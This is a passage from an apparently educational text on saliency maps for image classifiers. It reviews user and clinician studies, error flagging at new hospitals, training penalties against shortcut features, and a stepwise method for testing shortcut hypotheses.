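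The three tasks each had two classes. In one, the network told wolves from huskies by the background. In another, it told two plant families apart by their leaves, which is hard for people without training. In the third, it classified kit foxes and red foxes, and half of its predictions were wrong. The table shows how often participants guessed the network's answer, averaged over the three tests.

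| Maps seen while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The type of map had a medium effect for wolves and huskies (η² = 0.089), a small one for leaves (η² = 0.042) and no significant effect for foxes. The methods that did best on the deletion test were not the most useful to people.

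The wolf task resembles the sufficient context pattern. Once people see that the snow is highlighted, they can predict what the network will do. The fox task is closer to the confuser pattern, since both species have the same parts and the error depends on how the network interprets them. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail here because they show where the evidence is but not what the network detects there. Each task used only one pair of classes, so this explanation is not firmly established, but it fits the limits of overlap scores. We expect the patterns to be more useful for finding shortcuts than for explaining confusers.

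Maps can also make wrong predictions look right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one type of study, participants saw a prediction with its map and judged whether it was correct. The class names were hidden, so they had to rely on the map. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4% of the right predictions about birds and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

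In another type of task, people saw maps for four possible classes and picked the correct class. For birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. Since no group judged the predictions without maps, the high acceptance rates could also reflect a general tendency to say yes. People's confidence had almost no correlation with how well the maps matched the object, so they were not judging by overlap alone.

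### Experiments with doctors

The results with doctors are mixed. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with help from an AI system. Their balanced accuracy was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without (p = 0.010). Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%. If that is the share of lesions they found, the explanations helped by reducing false alarms, raising the share of healthy X-rays judged correctly from about 68% to 77%.

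The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. A small expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found 81.7% accuracy with saliency maps and 75% without, but it had too few participants to rule out chance (p = 0.09).

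Catching a faulty model is closer to the patterns' intended use. A randomised study in *JAMA* tested this with hospital clinicians diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3% and that explanations did not reduce the harm.

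None of these experiments tested lists sorted by pattern. A clinician with one patient and one saliency map has a harder task than an analyst who can compare hundreds of maps and knows which predictions were wrong.

### Flagging errors without labels

Analysts can sort cases by pattern only if they know whether each prediction is right. Once a model is in use, they have only the prediction and the map, and low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the prediction is wrong.

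Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on 303,768 decisions by each of two networks, one convolutional and the other a transformer. They trained both networks on X-rays from one American hospital and also tested them on X-rays from another American hospital and two in Vietnam. For each map they divided the share of saliency inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so 1 is the chance level.

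For the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the network had detected a disease correctly or raised a false alarm, so by this measure the false alarms looked just as plausible as the correct detections. Adding the measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence never raised the detector's ROC-AUC by more than 0.011.

For the convolutional network, the relation between saliency and error even reversed between hospitals. The detector had learned at the training hospital that saliency concentrated on the chest was a slight sign of error, but in Vietnam it was a sign of a correct prediction, so adding this measure made the detector worse. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the change to differences in which diseases the network detected and how often it was wrong about each.

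Confidence was a better filter for false alarms than saliency on the chest. Keeping the half of the positive predictions in which this network was most confident cut the share of false alarms in Vietnam from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most saliency on the chest cut it only to 50%. The whole chest is a very loose version of G, and an outline of the lesion might have given a clearer signal, but a hospital would have such outlines only for patients it had already diagnosed.

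### Training a network to use the true features

If a network relies on the wrong features, one remedy is to penalise it for doing so during training. Ross and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name "right for the right reasons". For two classes with probabilities p₀ and p₁, the network minimises

classification loss + λ Σ (∂(log p₀ + log p₁)/∂xᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all pixels i outside G, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the network from responding to small changes in the context.

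The gradient penalty does not guarantee that the context is unneeded or insufficient. For example, if a network's probabilities depend only on min(1, x1 + x2), where x2 is the background, their gradients at (1, 1) are 0, and so is the penalty. But x2 alone would still be sufficient for the prediction.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this method and several others in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They first used artificial images in which a corner marker predicted the label during training but the opposite label in new images. An ordinary network learned to rely on the marker and got every new image wrong. Penalising saliency outside G prevented this, and networks whose saliency overlapped better with G also did better on new images.

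They then built two X-ray datasets with similar misleading correlations. In one, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital, while 90% of those in the test data came from another. In the other, the direction of the X-ray was correlated with pneumonia in the training data, and this correlation was reversed in the test data. The table shows averages over 10 training runs, with IoU computed from integrated gradients.

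| Training method | Heart, ROC-AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, ROC-AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask, a similar penalty | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Context shuffled in training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

ActDiff penalises the network when shuffling the pixels outside G changes its internal representation of an image. On pneumonia, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, although IoU fell. GradMask had a higher IoU there but did no better than chance. So several methods made the networks more reliable on the altered test data, but a higher IoU was not a dependable sign of improvement. When the data contained no spurious correlation, ActDiff lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for the heart and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia.

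The annotation may be part of the explanation. For the heart, G was a circle that excluded only the edges of the X-ray, so a high IoU did not mean that the network was using the heart. Viviano and colleagues also point out that misleading features can lie inside G, where none of these methods removes them. For example, a different hospital or X-ray direction changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the background.

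Overlap can also change a lot while accuracy stays about the same. Baniecki and colleagues moved Grad-CAM maps onto or off the annotated area through extra training that penalized the squared difference between the map and the annotation, or its inverse. They tried this on a widening of the central chest as well as the collapsed lung. For the widening, the hit rate was 0.36 originally, 0.93 after training the maps to point inside the area, and 0.00 after training them to point outside. Both retrained networks had a ROC-AUC of 0.87.

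A developer could make most correct predictions look human aligned without making the network any more reliable. Once someone has trained a network to increase the overlap between its salient features and the features people annotated, an analyst should judge it by other tests, such as removing input features.

### From a pattern to a tested explanation

The patterns are most useful for choosing what to test. A reasonable procedure has five steps, illustrated here with the snowmobile and the helmet.

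1. Sort the predictions. Compute maps for the predicted class with one saliency method and one threshold, then group the predictions by coverage and correctness. Do the same with edge maps, to see how much of the overlap comes from objects that simply stand out.

2. Inspect a random sample from each group, not only the most striking cases. If 5% of a group share a problem, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Check the labels and annotations before blaming the network. Keep looking after finding one problem, since Müller cites evidence that AI experts tend to stop searching at that point.

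3. Write down a hypothesis that a test could refute. "The network uses context" is too vague. "The network answers 'snowmobile' when it sees a helmet, with or without the machine" predicts specific results.

4. Remove or edit the features. Mask the machine, then the helmet, then both, and run the network each time. Repeat with another masking baseline, and mask an irrelevant area of the same size as a control. For a confuser, edit parts of the object instead of masking all of it.

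5. Test on new data where the association breaks. Collect photographs of snowmobiles without helmets and of helmets without snowmobiles, and measure how often the network answers "snowmobile" on each.

The last step is to measure how much the shortcut matters. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that was trained on images with a planted marker and scored 98.0% on test images with the marker and 63.0% on images without it. On the unmarked images, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell in the marker's corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the plain saliency map. An analyst using only the plain map could have underestimated the problem, but the drop in accuracy would have revealed it without any map.
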